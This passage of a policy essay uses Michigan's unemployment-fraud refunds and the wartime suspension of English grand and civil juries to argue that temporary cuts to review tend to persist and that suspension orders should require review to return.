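Michigan refunded about $20.8 million, but most people whose findings it reversed were not due a refund. In the first batch, the agency was repaying 2,571 people, about one for every eight reversals. In the second round, it owed refunds in 13 per cent of reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Often it had never collected the penalty, so it cancelled the debt instead. Cancelling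 a $5,000 debt helps a person considerably, but it doesn't make up for the years they spent believing they owed it.

Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who brought a class action for claimants, told Michigan Public (2017) that the refunds were "a drop in the bucket". A refund returns the money the agency took but doesn't cover the harm caused by going without it, such as interest on a loan or a missed rent payment. A Michigan appeal court dismissed the class action in July 2017. Five years later the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

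When an agency can't reverse a decision, it can still offer the nearest substitute. It might pay compensation, give the person priority for the next place, extend a deadline the mistake made them miss, or write a letter they can show to a lender. A fixed payment for each kind of harm is quicker than asking thousands of people to prove their losses, though it will overpay some and underpay others. People with unusually large losses should be able to claim more.

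When an agency suspends review, it should set aside money for reopening cases. Otherwise, the officials who decide how many cases to reopen will have to pay for the work from the budget that funds every other service, which will give them a reason to find few mistakes.

### Why temporary measures last

Even a well-planned return to review can fail to happen, partly because of money. The Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a report by the small-business association SBAM. MiDAS began only partway through that period, so it can't explain all the growth. But a later state budget seems to have drawn $68 million from the fund. Once a budget depends on penalties from unreviewed decisions, or on no longer paying reviewers' salaries, restoring review requires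 finding money elsewhere.

Review may also be hard to restore because the agency has moved its reviewers to other jobs. If the agency kept no record of errors and nobody looked for harm, managers can truthfully say they know of none. People who want review back then have to argue for it without evidence, as critics of Northern Ireland's trials without juries do.

These reasons sound plausible, but a measure that outlasts its emergency may have lasted for other reasons. Britain never brought back its second cremation certificate, for example, but the certificate had been a weak safeguard and ministers already had a replacement in mind. English juries allow a test over a longer period, because Parliament cut back two kinds of jury during the First World War and both later declined.

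### Grand juries: suspended, restored, abolished

A grand jury of up to 23 people heard prosecution witnesses and decided whether there was enough evidence for a trial. An ordinary jury then tried the case. By 1917 magistrates had usually examined the evidence already, so a grand jury mostly repeated their work.

Sir Frederick Smith, the Attorney-General, asked Parliament to suspend grand juries "merely as a war measure" (Hansard, 1917). Jury service took people away from farming, shipping and other essential work. One MP, who chaired a local criminal court, described calling 24 farmers from their fields in July to approve the trial of a man who had already admitted his guilt. Another MP warned of "the thin edge of the wedge" and predicted that grand juries would not survive the suspension.

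At first he was wrong. The bill, in the text given by Hansard (1917), ended the suspension on 28 December after the war. In law the war ended on 31 August 1921, and grand juries were sitting again in the first week of January 1922. (A minister had said in 1919 that the suspension would last until six months after the war, but that would have kept them away until the end of February.)

Many grand jurors were annoyed to be back. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords that he had received more than forty protests from jurors (Hansard, 1923). He put the wartime saving in London alone at £10,000 to £12,000 a year and said that, as far as he knew, no harm had resulted from the suspension. But most judges wanted to keep grand juries for the gravest cases, and attempts in the 1920s to abolish them for less serious ones failed.

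Parliament abolished grand juries in 1933, except for one that it kept for a few rare cases. The Lord Chancellor of the day again said that nobody knew of any injustice from the suspension, and added that the courts had summoned 22,272 people for grand jury service in 1931 (Hansard, 1933). The Attorney-General told the Commons that grand juries threw out fewer than 1 per cent of the cases they saw (Hansard, 1933).

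The claim of "no known injustice" is weak evidence, since ministers cited no count of wartime defendants whom a grand jury would have spared a trial. The 1 per cent figure is much stronger evidence, because it means the suspension could have put only a small number of extra people on trial, and an ordinary jury could still acquit them.

The suspension probably helped the case for abolition, because ministers could say that the courts had managed without grand juries for almost five years, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. MPs had been proposing abolition since 1837, according to Shire Hall Dorset, a museum in a former courthouse, and a Royal Commission had recommended it in 1913. A member of the commission told the Commons in 1917 that without the war, grand juries would already have been abolished.

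The way grand juries came back also fits the reasons why temporary measures last. Suspending them had produced a real saving, and nobody had a record of errors, but a court could restore them without trained staff by summoning 23 people. An agency that has lost its reviewers can't restore review this way.

### Civil juries: a limit that outlived the war

Civil juries, which decided private disputes such as injury claims, fared differently. The Juries Act 1918 let people insist on a jury only in certain cases, mainly those about fraud or a person's reputation. Other cases had no jury unless the judge thought one more suitable. The Lord Chancellor said that businesses had lost so many staff to the war that their owners couldn't spare the time to serve, and that the bill "does not propose any permanent change" (Hansard (1918)).

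The limits were due to end six months after the war. When asked in November 1920 why they were still in force, the Attorney-General replied that the reasons of "public time and convenience" behind them "still continue" (Hansard, 1920). Convenience is a much weaker reason than a wartime shortage of people, and it always applies. That year, before the wartime limits could expire, Parliament replaced them with permanent ones.

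Judges in the Court of Appeal objected in 1922 that the new Act had taken away an ancient right. Governments of both main parties then tried to restore it, but bills in 1923 and 1924 failed. The government's 1925 bill restored the pre-war position, according to Hansard (1925). The limits had lasted seven years. But in 1933 Parliament let judges decide whether most civil cases needed a jury.

The decline of civil juries began long before the First World War. Bullock (2023), in *The Abolition of the Right to Trial by Jury in Civil Cases*, traces it from 1854, when people in civil cases first gained the option of giving up a jury, and treats the 1918 Act as one of several steps. A committee had recommended very similar limits in 1913. This history and the restoration of 1925 are hard to reconcile with a recent article in The Critic, which calls the general abolition of civil juries "a result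 of the First World War".

The government's reasons in 1933 were mostly new. Some cases were waiting ten months for a trial, a jury could make a trial two or three times as long, and 70 per cent of ordinary jury actions were about road accidents. The growth of motoring may therefore have contributed more than the war to the end of the civil jury. The war probably brought the change forward and gave lawyers several years' practice working without juries, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the final decision.

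The 1933 law let judges decide whether to use a jury in civil cases, and Bullock found that they routinely chose to sit alone. By 1965 juries heard only 2 per cent of civil cases, according to Inforrm's *Libel jury trials some historical background* (2012). Human review could decline in the same way if an agency restores it only where a manager thinks a case needs it. The order that suspends review should therefore require its return for every case that had it before, and leave any permanent cut to a separate decision.
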